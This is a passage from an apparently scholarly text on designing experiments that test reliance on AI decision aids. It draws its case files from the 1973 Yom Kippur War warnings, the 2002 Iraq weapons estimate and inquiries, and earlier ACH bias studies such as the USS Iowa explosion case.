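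Even the official history needs checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Intelligence History of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* lists several errors that the Israeli journalist Amir Oren found in the CIA's 2013 publication. A caption describes Israeli soldiers as Egyptians, and the editors wrongly say that the belief that Sadat would wait for fighter planes came from the lessons of the 1967 war.

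### Will there be war, and when?

"Will there be war?" is a poor question because it has no deadline and does not define war. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes a useful check from a forecasting exercise for Israel's foreign minister. Lanir and Kahneman kept an event on their list only if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether it would happen. Their list separated a war of attrition from all-out war, and every event had the same deadline, the end of 1975. "Will Egypt or Syria begin an all-out attack on Israeli forces by the end of October 12?" would pass this test.

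A forecast from earlier in 1973 shows why the deadline matters. On May 31 the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that war between Egypt and Israel was a "better than even bet" by autumn (National Security Archive, 2013). Roger Merrick, who wrote the memorandum, later remembered the period as six months. The attack came about two weeks after autumn began, so a strict marker could call the forecast wrong even though it was right by Merrick's six-month deadline. The forecast was also conditional on an upcoming United Nations debate bringing no convincing progress.

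A longer deadline also makes "yes" much easier to justify. An analyst who believed there was a 50% chance of war within six months, and had no reason to think one week more likely than another, would put the chance in any particular week below 3%. That analyst could agree with the May memorandum and still call war unlikely in the first week of October. To answer "yes" to the question about October 12, participants need evidence about timing, such as the Soviet departures.

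"Should Israel call up its reserves?" is a different kind of question. The Agranat Commission thought the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week and an extensive one by Friday morning, October 5, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. A participant could therefore sensibly recommend a call-up while thinking war improbable. If, hypothetically, being caught without reserves would do 20 times as much harm as a needless call-up, then a call-up is worthwhile once the chance of war exceeds about 5%.

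No later discovery can show that 20 is the right ratio. Mobilization might also change what happened next. CIA analysts worried that if Syria and Israel each mobilized in response to the other, they could end up in clashes neither wanted. An experimenter can ask about the reserves to see how participants turn a probability into advice, but should score reliance only on the question about the attack.

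People may also neglect small probabilities when they make such decisions. Lanir and Kahneman's experts thought failed peace talks would raise the chance of war with Syria by ten percentage points, and the head of the foreign ministry called this "a small difference". Kahneman was shocked, because a tenth of the harm of an all-out war is a great deal of harm. A participant who moves from 5% to 15% after reading the aid's advice has made a change that could matter enormously, but they would still count as answering "no".

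### The commission's verdict and its limits

This case has one dominant official inquiry, unlike the dispute over Iraq's weapons, where several inquiries disagreed. The government set up the inquiry in November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. It held 140 sessions and heard 58 witnesses before publishing a partial report on April 1, 1974.

The commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Analysts clung to the conception after it had become obsolete. Zeira had promised the army enough warning for an orderly call-up, which the commission thought he had no grounds to do. And in the last days before the war, analysts explained away the warnings as signs of an Egyptian exercise and a Syrian defensive deployment. The army trusted Zeira's promise so completely that nobody had prepared a detailed plan for the regular forces alone to hold off a surprise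 attack on both fronts.

The commission recommended removing Zeira, Elazar, and Arye Shalev, who was Zeira's deputy for research. It found no fault with the defense minister, Moshe Dayan. It reasoned that he did not have to order precautions beyond those his military advisers recommended. It praised Meir for ordering full mobilization on the morning of the attack.

Elazar protested to the cabinet that the commission had not judged him and Dayan "according to the same criteria". Both men had accepted the same wrong advice from Zeira. The commission in effect considered it reasonable for a civilian minister to rely on that advice, but unreasonable for a general who had the data to see that the army needed reserves. This distinction is defensible, but it depends on what each man's job required, so an experimenter who wanted to score participants against the commission's verdict would first have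 to decide which man's role they were playing.

The commission's remit also limited its verdict. The cabinet asked it to examine the intelligence and decisions of the days before the war, the army's readiness, and the fighting until Israel contained the attack. In January 1974 several ministers proposed adding the later fighting, but the cabinet left the remit unchanged. The commission itself chose to judge only the ministers' direct responsibility, not their political responsibility for their subordinates' conduct. Justice Minister Haim Zadok therefore told the cabinet that the report had not absolved Meir and Dayan of political responsibility, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*.

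Many people still saw it as an acquittal. Yitzhak Rabin, then the labor minister, asked whether the cabinet could send the report back. Rabin said in a 1980 interview, described by Al-Monitor (2013), that he could not accept holding the army responsible but not the politicians. Meir resigned on April 10 after protests and a revolt in her party. The news agency JTA reported that the commission again avoided the political level in its final report, on the grounds that its task was to investigate how the military had conducted the war.

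The evidence is mixed on how far the politicians shared the fault. According to Israel National News, Zamir testified that officials had kept important information from Meir because they were still debating whether they were seeing a war or an exercise and did not want to give her an incomplete report. But Meir had long excluded most ministers from security matters. On October 5 she called an urgent meeting of only those ministers who were in Tel Aviv, and one of the others complained that he first heard of a possible war at noon the next day. A fuller cabinet might have asked harder questions, but it would have heard the same assessment, because only military intelligence was responsible for making one.

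### Zeira's listening devices

In its published report, the commission criticized Zeira for failing to use "additional measures that were at his disposal" but did not say what they were. They were almost certainly the "special means", battery-operated listening devices that Israel had placed inside Egypt. Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded the signals interception unit, had assured Meir in 1972 that the devices would give warning of an Egyptian attack. Zeira testified that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong.

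Yet Zeira ran the devices for only a few hours, several days before the war, and they picked up nothing unusual. Scholars and former officers say he refused to use them earlier because he did not expect an attack and did not want to put them at risk. Zeira disputes this. Bar-Joseph, who has written extensively on the war, makes the more serious accusation that Zeira let his superiors believe the devices were working when they were off. Israel's leaders clearly took the lack of alarming intercepts as reassurance. It is harder to establish whether Zeira meant to mislead them, and many details of the devices are still secret.

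The dispute affects how an experimenter should describe this evidence. Participants who are told only that the devices have detected nothing are in the ministers' position. Adding that the devices ran for only a few hours puts them in Zeira's position and makes the silence almost worthless as evidence. As with the missing photographs of western Cuba, participants need to know how thorough the search was before they can judge what finding nothing means. An AI aid that cited the silence without mentioning the hours would be giving the kind of bad advice that misled the Israeli government.

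### Whose side was Marwan on?

Marwan was the source Zamir met in London on the night before the war. He had asked for the meeting two days before the attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned*. Middle East Eye reports that, in transcripts the Mossad released in 2023, he said there was a "99 percent chance" of war the next day. Zeira has long argued that Marwan was a double agent who deceived Zamir. Ahron Bregman, the historian who exposed Marwan's identity, agrees and calls Marwan "the jewel in the crown of the Egyptian deception plan" in The Jewish Chronicle. Bar-Joseph rejects the double-agent theory in *A Question of Loyalty* and concludes that Marwan was the best source the Mossad ever had.

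In 2025 the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* published an investigation by Ronen Bergman, who had obtained unpublished intelligence files. Ynet's summary of the findings, *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy*, reports that from late August 1973 Marwan attended meetings at which Sadat and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, planned the war and chose October 6 as the date. It says Marwan then gave the Mossad other dates and suggested that war would not break out. Bergman also quotes posthumously released remarks in which Shlomo Gazit, Zeira's successor, described Marwan as central to Egypt's deception. The Mossad called the findings "baseless".

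If Marwan knew the date for more than a month and hid it, that is strong evidence against his loyalty. But disloyalty does not easily explain why he reported Sadat's change of plan, which undermined an assumption Egypt would have wanted Israel to keep. His final warning is also hard to explain, since it led Israel to mobilize before the first shots. Those who suspect Marwan reply that the warning was vague and came too late. It did give the wrong hour, so Israel expected the attack at six in the evening instead of two in the afternoon, but its wording, which included "99 percent" and "tomorrow", was not especially vague.

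Nearly everyone in this argument has something to defend. If Marwan was a double agent, more of the blame shifts from Zeira to the Mossad. Israeli observers criticized the Mossad's 2023 book about the war as an attempt to praise the agency, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Mossad Reveals Documents to Justify Failures of October War*. Egyptian commentators welcomed Bergman's findings as proof that their own intelligence service was brilliant.

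An experimenter can score the question about the attack without settling whether Marwan was a double agent. The file should describe him as the Mossad saw him on October 5, as an exceptionally good source, and include any false alarms he had raised by then. Mentioning the possibility that he was a double agent would give participants a suspicion that became public only decades later.

### One warning, as people could read it in 1976 and today

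The NSA warned the CIA on October 4, before the cut-off, so the warning could go into a file about the American side. The amount of it that an experimenter could include has varied over time.

In 1976 *The Village Voice* printed a leaked report by a congressional committee. Readers learned that an NSA briefer had insisted, two days before the war, that unusual Arab movements pointed to imminent hostilities, and that the NSA had produced hundreds of reports a week. A file from that time could have contained a sentence about the briefing, but no explanation of why the NSA was so worried or why the CIA was unconvinced.

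*NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023) compares that account with what the NSA has declassified since. When the agency released its internal history in 2007, it withheld a passage calling the briefing one of the "legends of American cryptologic history", but it restored the passage in 2013. Two short articles released in 2014 describe the briefer as a talented and convincing young woman and say that a senior NSA official had expected war from early on. Keeley also links the NSA's alarm to changes in how Egypt protected its military communications, which CIA analysts interpreted as part of an exercise.

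In 1976 the warning looked like one opinion among many. Today an experimenter could present it as the view of specialists who had noticed a technical change that other analysts did not understand, which would make it much more persuasive, perhaps too much so. The NSA's historians wrote their accounts decades after the war and had a strong incentive to emphasize the agency's success. Almost all the original intercept reports are still secret, so participants could read what the NSA concluded but could not check it against the evidence. An experimenter could reasonably use the briefing as the aid's correct advice, but would have little supporting evidence to put in the file.

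Other documents have changed just as much. When the CIA first released the December 1973 review, it withheld everything on pages 5 to 20. A government appeals panel later released much of that material, and the National Security Archive's *The Secrecy Court of Last Resort* (2009) published it. The newly released pages quoted Merrick's forecast from May, but State Department historians with security clearances could not find the memorandum itself, and it became public only in 2013. Someone who built a file from the first release would have seen no sign that any American office had thought war more likely than not.

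More releases came around the war's fiftieth anniversary in October 2023. Israel opened a large collection of documents and photographs in May 2023, according to Israel Hayom's *Declassified Yom Kippur War archives highlight painful intel lapses* (2023). Al Majalla reports that Egypt's defense ministry published thousands of its own documents early in 2024. The Egyptian papers cannot go into the file, because no Israeli or American analyst had them in October 1973. But they might show how firmly Sadat had committed to attacking by October 5, and so how fair it is to mark down a participant who doubted the attack.

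## Iraq's weapons, 2002: one estimate, many claims and several inquiries

In October 2002, while American politicians argued about going to war, the intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of weapons experts, then searched Iraq and found almost none of what the agencies had described.

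The Cuban and Yom Kippur files each center on one main question, but the Iraq file can supply half a dozen or more because the estimate covers several kinds of weapon. The file should end at the start of October 2002, just before the agencies issued the estimate. Most of its contents would have to come from earlier papers, because the agencies wrote the estimate in a hurry. They had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons until members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked for one that September, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report.

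### Seven claims

The claims and dissents in the table below come mainly from the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The findings come from the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). The commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, compared the estimate with what the Survey Group found.

| Claim | Stated confidence or wording | Dissent | Postwar finding |
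|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program | Moderate confidence | State Department's intelligence bureau | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for enriching uranium | "Compelling evidence" of a revived program, in most agencies' view | State Department's bureau and the Energy Department | Rockets best explain the purchases |
| Iraq had biological weapons | High confidence | None | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 |
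| Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents | Stated as fact | None | No evidence of any |
| Iraq had chemical weapons, with 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | High confidence in the weapons, "probably" for the amount | None | No substantial stocks |
| Iraq was developing a drone to deliver biological agents | "Probably" | Air Force intelligence, which thought its main role was reconnaissance | Wrong, according to the commission |
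| Iraq had missiles that could fly beyond the UN limit of 150 km | High confidence | None | Correct |

The confidence levels are easy to misreport. In the Federation of American Scientists' web copy of the key judgments, the headings are misplaced, so "moderate confidence" appears above claims that the agencies held with high confidence. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs, including the nuclear one, but only moderate confidence that it was rebuilding the nuclear program. An experimenter who words a question about the nuclear program loosely could make the aid sound more confident than the agencies were.

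The test should exclude claims that nothing could confirm or refute. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq could build a bomb within a year of acquiring enough weapons-grade material, but Iraq never acquired it. They had low confidence about when Saddam would use his chemical and biological weapons, but he turned out not to have any.

Six of the seven remaining claims were wrong, and all six exaggerated the threat. A participant who distrusted every alarming claim would therefore get six of the seven right without reading the file. To prevent this, the aid should give correct advice on some claims and wrong advice on others instead of just repeating the estimate. The file also needs more questions like the one about missiles, where the alarming answer is correct.

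These seven questions are also not independent. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that evidence of one kind of weapon made the others more plausible, since a government secretly making one kind would probably make others. Reports about biological weapons apparently led analysts of the chemical program to raise their estimates. If an aid persuades a participant on one question, the participant may change several answers, and an experimenter who counted each change separately would overstate the evidence.

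### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminum alloy. Iraq wanted more than 100,000 of them, according to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003). CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube called a rotor. The spinning separates out the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for 81-millimeter artillery rockets. "Does Iraq want these tubes mainly for centrifuges?" is a good test question because, as the WMD Commission stressed, analysts could have answered it from facts they already had or could easily have found.

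The best evidence that the tubes were for rockets was that the ones Iraq now wanted had exactly the same dimensions as those in its Nasser 81 rocket, which Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 was made with the same alloy. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be for rockets, partly because the walls seemed too thick. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser's dimensions, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001. The center's mistaken judgment made CIA analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges.

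The tubes would also have made poor centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that they could enrich uranium, but that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough for one bomb a year. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that it had used cruder aluminum rotors before the 1991 Gulf War. This is a fair answer on efficiency, but it does not explain why the tubes fit the rocket so exactly.

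Iraq's demand for very precise manufacture seemed odd for a rocket, but the Energy Department answered that inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy a design, and that Iraq had demanded even more precision in its earlier centrifuges. The agencies also took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much Iraq wanted the tubes, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story, so they saw even evidence for rockets as support for centrifuges.

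After the war the Survey Group found no sign of a program to build centrifuges from 81-millimeter tubes. However, it found that shortly before the invasion Iraq was accepting lower-quality homemade tubes for the same rockets, which makes it less clear why it needed such precise foreign ones. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and officials' fear of their superiors. That explanation is plausible, and the evidence for "rockets" is strong enough to treat it as the correct answer when scoring.

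The experimenter has to decide whether to include the Nasser's dimensions, which would let a participant check the aid's advice by comparing two sets of figures. A participant who lacks them is in the position of the Army's analysts and has good reason to believe advice that the tubes do not fit a rocket. Giving the dimensions to only one of two groups would show whether people check advice when they can.

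Another advantage of the tubes over the Cuban case is that both sides wrote detailed technical assessments before the cut-off, so the aid's right and wrong advice can both draw on real expert arguments. The wrong advice could even include the CIA's true statement to policymakers that the agencies all agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, though this is weak evidence of what Iraq wanted them for. The case has to leave out the results of a second round of tests, which spun the tubes at higher speeds in January 2003.

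The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still wrongly thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because of other purchases and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Its analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't. A participant who learned from the tubes to trust the Energy Department would get the question about the nuclear program wrong.

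The State Department's bureau did better, but its dissent is harder to turn into advice. The bureau thought it "far more likely" that the tubes had another purpose, and the aid can use that judgment as its correct advice about the tubes. The bureau also wrote that Iraq might be pursuing a nuclear program but that the evidence was inadequate to say so. No discovery in Iraq could show whether the evidence had been adequate.

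The file can include a foreign service's report that Niger planned to sell uranium to Iraq and the State Department bureau's view that such claims were "highly dubious", but not the later discovery that documents about the sale were forged. An Italian journalist gave those documents to the American embassy in Rome on October 9, and the CIA did not withdraw its reports until the following April.

### Curveball

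The claim about mobile biological plants came mostly from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his account to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was reliable. The WMD Commission concluded that he had made the story up.

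Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to confirm the story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never withdrew that source's report, and analysts used it in the estimate. An AI aid that counted reports instead of sources would make the case look far stronger than it was. The commission found that the president's daily briefings had created the same false impression, because repeated items could all come from one source.

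CIA analysts had several warnings about Curveball before October 2002:

- In May 2000 an American official who met him noticed that he seemed hungover. He also spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
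- In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that much of his reporting was probably true, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

The CIA did not share its messages about Curveball's erratic behavior with analysts at other agencies, so participants playing CIA analysts should see more of these warnings than those playing analysts elsewhere. A participant who accepts the aid's claim about mobile plants after reading the warnings has probably trusted the aid too much. Accepting the claim without having read them may be a reasonable error, as the Cuba estimators' error perhaps was, but both participants would be scored the same on the two ratios.

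### What the search could not settle

Some of the wrong claims were partly true. Iraq had kept trained scientists and equipment with civilian or military uses, and the Survey Group judged that Iraq's intelligence service continued small-scale biological work after 1996. According to the Acronym Institute, the group's first head, David Kay, reported a secret network of laboratories suitable for weapons research but no weapons. So the answer to "Did Iraq have a biological weapons program?" depends on what counts as a program. "Did Iraq have trucks equipped to make biological agents?" is a much safer question. The question about chemical weapons should name an amount, such as 100 tons, because the finding of no "substantial" stocks doesn't rule out remnants.

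Saddam's intentions are even harder to establish. The Iraq Inquiry quotes the Survey Group's conclusion that he wanted to escape international sanctions while "preserving the capability to reconstitute" his weapons. But the group had no written plan as evidence. Charles Duelfer, who led the search when it ended, explained why in his report as Special Advisor to the DCI (2004). Saddam often guided his officials by hints, they guessed at what he wanted, and in captivity he was trying to shape how history would see him. Duelfer thought the lack of documents was "not meaningful one way or the other".

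That may be an accurate account of how Saddam ruled. But before the war, analysts had similarly explained the lack of visible weapons by assuming that Iraq was hiding them. If missing evidence cannot count against a claim, an experimenter should not mark participants wrong for doubting the claim.

Duelfer also objected to reducing Iraq's history to the question of whether weapons existed at one moment. His objection is sound for understanding Saddam, but a test of reliance needs that kind of question.

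### What each inquiry could examine

Several inquiries into these errors agreed that the agencies were too certain. They differed on the role of politics, partly because they were allowed to examine different things.

| Inquiry | What it examined | What it concluded about politics |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | American prewar intelligence | No evidence that officials pressed analysts to change their judgments about weapons |
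| Butler review, 2004 | British intelligence on weapons | No deliberate distortion by the intelligence services |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | The American agencies' work, but not how officials used it | No evidence of political pressure on the assessments |
| Senate committee, 2008 | American officials' public statements | Claims about weapons mostly matched the intelligence but left out disagreements; claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda did not match it |
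| Chilcot inquiry, 2016 | Britain's whole involvement in the war | Prime Minister Tony Blair's government presented the threat with unjustified certainty |

These conclusions are compatible, because analysts can reach a judgment without pressure and politicians can then exaggerate it. *How the Iraq War led to a legacy of public mistrust* (Gaskarth, 2020) gives a British example. Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative", but the Butler review showed that officials considered it "sporadic and patchy". The Senate committee also published *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), which compared the prewar assessments with what investigators later learned. This comparison is closer to an answer key than a ruling on blame would be.

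The inquiries also differed in how harshly they judged the analysts. The WMD Commission thought it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but criticized analysts for letting this suspicion harden until they demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have them. The Senate committee's 2004 report blamed "groupthink" and a habit of building new judgments on old ones without passing on the doubts about the earlier judgments. The Chilcot inquiry found that neither British intelligence nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

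The inquiries that found no pressure on analysts relied heavily on what analysts told them, and people may not admit to giving in to pressure or even know that they did. Richard Kerr, who led a CIA review, told a Senate interviewer that some people always feel pressure. When the interviewer said the committee could not find any of them, Kerr answered, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

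Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the WMD Commission's own report describes political pressure. Managers forced out one analyst who said Curveball had lied and another who wanted to reassess the claims about chemical weapons. But both episodes appear to date from after the invasion, so they are evidence that the CIA treated dissenters badly but cannot explain what analysts wrote in October 2002.

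### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

Jervis accepts that analysts made serious, avoidable mistakes, but argues that correcting them would have made the agencies less certain without changing their basic conclusion. He compares the evidence against Saddam to a case strong enough to win a civil suit but not a criminal trial. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, hidden large programs and obstructed inspectors. Even opponents of the war did not propose the explanation most people now accept, and the State Department's intelligence bureau said only that the evidence for a nuclear program fell short.

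Jervis also doubts that the inquiries would have condemned the same methods if the weapons had turned up. In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017) he makes a similar point about the Chilcot inquiry, which existed only because so many people thought the war had failed.

Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995 and told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. Jervis discusses this account, which makes his argument look weaker, and cannot explain why the agencies paid so little attention to it. Kamel might have lied or had outdated information, but his account gave analysts a reason to consider that the weapons were gone, so it belongs in the case file.

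Jervis first believed that political pressure explained the error, but he changed his mind. The CIA had begun to interpret the tubes as centrifuge parts in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure. The agencies also refused to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, although the administration pushed them hard to do so. Foreign intelligence services, even in countries that opposed the war, seemed to believe that Iraq had active weapons programs.

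The journalist Thomas Powers disputed this in an exchange with Jervis in The New York Review of Books (2010). Powers said that Russia, France, Canada and Germany had not shared the American view, and that Germany had warned the CIA about Curveball. In his account, the White House needed a frightening estimate to persuade Congress, and the CIA supplied one. If Powers is right about the other countries, Jervis loses one of his comparisons. But the early date of the CIA's view of the tubes and the agencies' resistance on al-Qaeda still count against political pressure as the main cause.

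Cake goes further than Powers, arguing in *America's Alleged Intelligence Failure in the Prelude to Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2017) that working-level analysts understood Iraq correctly but senior officials distorted or suppressed their work. This argument fits the State Department's intelligence bureau better than the case of the aluminum tubes, where Army and CIA analysts themselves failed to make basic checks.

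Jervis does think politics mattered later. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in the fall of 2002, found nothing at a supposedly key biological weapons site and saw the tubes in use as rocket parts. The American and British agencies still did not reassess their conclusions. Jervis suspects that analysts had stopped looking hard at the evidence once war seemed certain. Powers replied that this late stage is "when politicization counts".

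As with Cuba, a second case file could extend to early March 2003 and include the inspectors' results. These results gave good reason to trust the estimate less, although they were not decisive because the inspectors had followed up only about half of Britain's leads. Participants in an experiment would face no political pressure over a war, so if they also ignored the new evidence, such pressure could not be the reason.

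### Scoring the weapons or scoring the analysts

*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a retired CIA analyst, proposed a rule for assigning blame. Under this rule, analysts are to blame if their regular methods would have worked but they did not use them. Managers are to blame if other priorities kept good methods out of regular use, and leaders are to blame if politics did. If no available method would have produced a sound judgment, the blame falls on history. On the tubes, the rule points to the analysts. On whether Iraq had any forbidden weapons at all, Jervis's argument points largely to history and Powers's to the leaders. The rule cannot settle which of them is right, because applying it requires knowing what better analysis would have found.

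An experimenter who scores participants on what they should have concluded has the same problem. Suppose a participant puts the probability that Iraq has at least 100 tons of chemical agent at 35%, then moves to 60% after reading an aid's argument for that figure. If the answer key follows Jervis, who thought the evidence favored weapons without proving them, the aid improved the participant's judgment. The WMD Commission thought the agencies should have come "much closer" to the truth. It named no figure, but an experimenter could reasonably take that to mean a probability below 50%, in which case the same advice made the participant's judgment worse.

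A key that records only what the searchers found avoids this dispute. Iraq did not have the 100 tons, so the aid was wrong and the participant moved the wrong way. But a yes-or-no version of that key would miss differences in confidence. Suppose two participants start at 80% and the aid gives 95%. One stays at 80% and the other moves to 95%. The advice and both first answers all count as yes, so the two ratios exclude both participants, even though the first resisted the overconfidence that every inquiry criticized. Recording the probabilities would show that the first participant ended 15 points closer to the truth than the second.

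The choice of answer key hardly matters for the tubes. The Survey Group concluded that they were for rockets, the commission thought a fair reading of the evidence available in 2002 should have led to the same conclusion, and Jervis also calls the agencies' analysis of them flawed. However, participants could recognize the case from the tubes alone, and researchers who have used the Iraq dispute in an experiment took care to disguise it.

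## Two experiments with real cases, and what happens when participants recognize one

Whitesmith (2020), in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, used the 2016 experiment that disguised the Iraq dispute to test whether Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) helps people weigh evidence fairly. A team at MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the American government, had tested the same technique in 2004 using the case of a deadly explosion aboard a battleship, with the real names left in. Neither experiment involved an AI aid, but a test of reliance could borrow a good deal from both.

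### Iraq under another name

British intelligence analysts learned a version of ACH from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office that sets standards for their work. Whitesmith wanted to know whether this version reduced two biases, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes (confirmation bias) and the tendency to give evidence more weight because it came first or last (serial position effects).

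The participants weighed two hypotheses about a disguised country, in a case that covered both biological and nuclear weapons. Whitesmith took most of the evidence from the WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, and added some details from a book by the journalist Bob Drogin. An official British review contained no further useful details. The appendix on the adaptation in Whitesmith's book is the best place to start for anyone planning a similar test, because a disguise can be judged only by comparing it with the original.

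The book's chapter on the experiment, *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020), reports that ACH made no statistically significant difference to either bias. When participants judged whether information was credible, the possibility that someone was lying or trying to deceive them influenced them most. They recorded these judgments, but the ACH scores left them out and the training gave no guidance on how to make them, so the technique did not help participants assess possible deception.

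The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Whitesmith calculated that it had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8), a 45% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5), and a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. Effect size here is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. These figures match a one-tailed comparison of two groups of 19, so the sample was probably about 38 people. By the same calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect would take about 50 people in each group. The result is therefore decent evidence against a large benefit from ACH, but only weak evidence that ACH has no benefit.

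Whitesmith also set every participant's starting belief at 50/50 before they read anything. This is reasonable for people who don't know the case, but not for anyone who recognizes it despite the disguise. A participant who realizes that the country is Iraq starts out nearly certain of the answer, and their memory of the case would look like a bias toward one hypothesis. In a test of reliance, the same participant could seem to be judging the AI's advice independently when they were remembering the answer.

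### The explosion on the USS Iowa

In April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret of the USS Iowa killed 47 sailors, and its cause has never been established. The Navy said one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, had set off the explosion deliberately to kill himself, relying mainly on an FBI reconstruction of his state of mind. The House Armed Services Committee strongly criticized both the FBI's report and the Navy's conclusion, partly because of a review of the evidence by 12 psychologists, as Poythress, Otto and colleagues (1993) recount in *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident*.

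Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave this case to 24 employees of a large research corporation. Twelve had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of nine and a half years. The participants had to judge three possible causes:

- A crewman rammed the bags of gunpowder into the gun too fast or too far.
- Friction built up static electricity, which made a spark.
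- Hartwig hid an incendiary device between the bags.

Everyone did the task by email in a single sitting of up to two hours. They read some background and then 60 items of evidence, in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among the three causes. Half the participants took a tutorial in ACH and filled in a table as they read, rating each item against each cause on a scale from −2 to +2. The others filled in a table only after the last round.

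The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early rounds would mislead participants. By the researchers' ratings, the first 15 items included four that supported the ramming theory, five that supported sabotage and only two that supported friction. No item counted against any cause until the third round. By the end, friction had nine items for it and two against, ramming had ten for and four against, and sabotage had eleven for and five against. Someone who weighed all the evidence as the researchers did should have moved toward friction.

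| Average points out of 100 | With ACH, after round 1 | With ACH, after round 4 | Without ACH, after round 1 | Without ACH, after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramming | 42.6 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Friction | 22.9 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 28.5 |
| Sabotage | 34.5 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 28.7 |

Both groups still favored ramming at the end. The ACH group moved nearly nine points toward friction and the other group moved slightly away from it, but individuals varied so widely that this difference could be due to chance. Over the four rounds, one person moved 42 points away from friction and another moved 40 points toward it.

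Cheikes and colleagues put more trust in another result. The more strongly people believed a theory about the cause after one round, the more weight they gave to the next round's evidence for it. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. People rarely misread which way the evidence pointed, rating an item in the opposite direction to the researchers only 14 times out of 984. But someone who already believed the theory might rate a supporting item +2, while someone who didn't might rate the same item +1 or 0.

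ACH seemed to reduce this effect only among people who had never been analysts. Their correlation was 0.77 without the technique and 0.19 with it. ACH made no significant difference among the former analysts. The result for non-analysts comes from only five people without ACH and seven with it. The statistical test also treated the nine observations from each person as independent, which makes the result look firmer than it is.

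The timing of the ratings is another weakness. People without ACH rated the evidence at the end, when they might have been justifying a view they had already settled on. Cheikes and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that the delay mattered, but they checked only the former analysts, and the large effect was among participants who were not former analysts.

Later researchers have questioned what the experiment measured. Dhami (2019) points out that studies of this kind induce confirmation bias in participants before testing whether ACH removes it. How well ACH works against an induced bias may be weak evidence about the habits analysts bring to work. Whitesmith thinks the result looks more like an order effect, in which participants gave too much weight to what they read first.

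A reliance experiment could adopt the rounds, whatever the bias is called. One group could get the aid's advice after the first 15 items, while their views are still forming, and another could get it at item 45, when they may already be discounting whatever contradicts them. If participants reject the same correct advice more often when it comes late, the experimenter learns something about under-reliance that a single before-and-after comparison would miss. But the later group will also have read more evidence, so the experimenter would need a third group that reads everything without advice.

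### What an unsettled cause is good for

Cheikes and colleagues chose the Iowa case because nobody had settled the cause. Each theory had serious evidence behind it, so the researchers could pick real items that made one theory look better early on and another later. They could show that belief affects how people weigh evidence without knowing the true cause, by comparing how people with different beliefs rated the same item.

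A study of reliance needs a case whose correct answer is known. If an aid recommends the friction theory and a participant raises that theory from 20 points to 60, the change shows how far the participant followed the aid, but without the correct answer nobody can say whether following it was a mistake.

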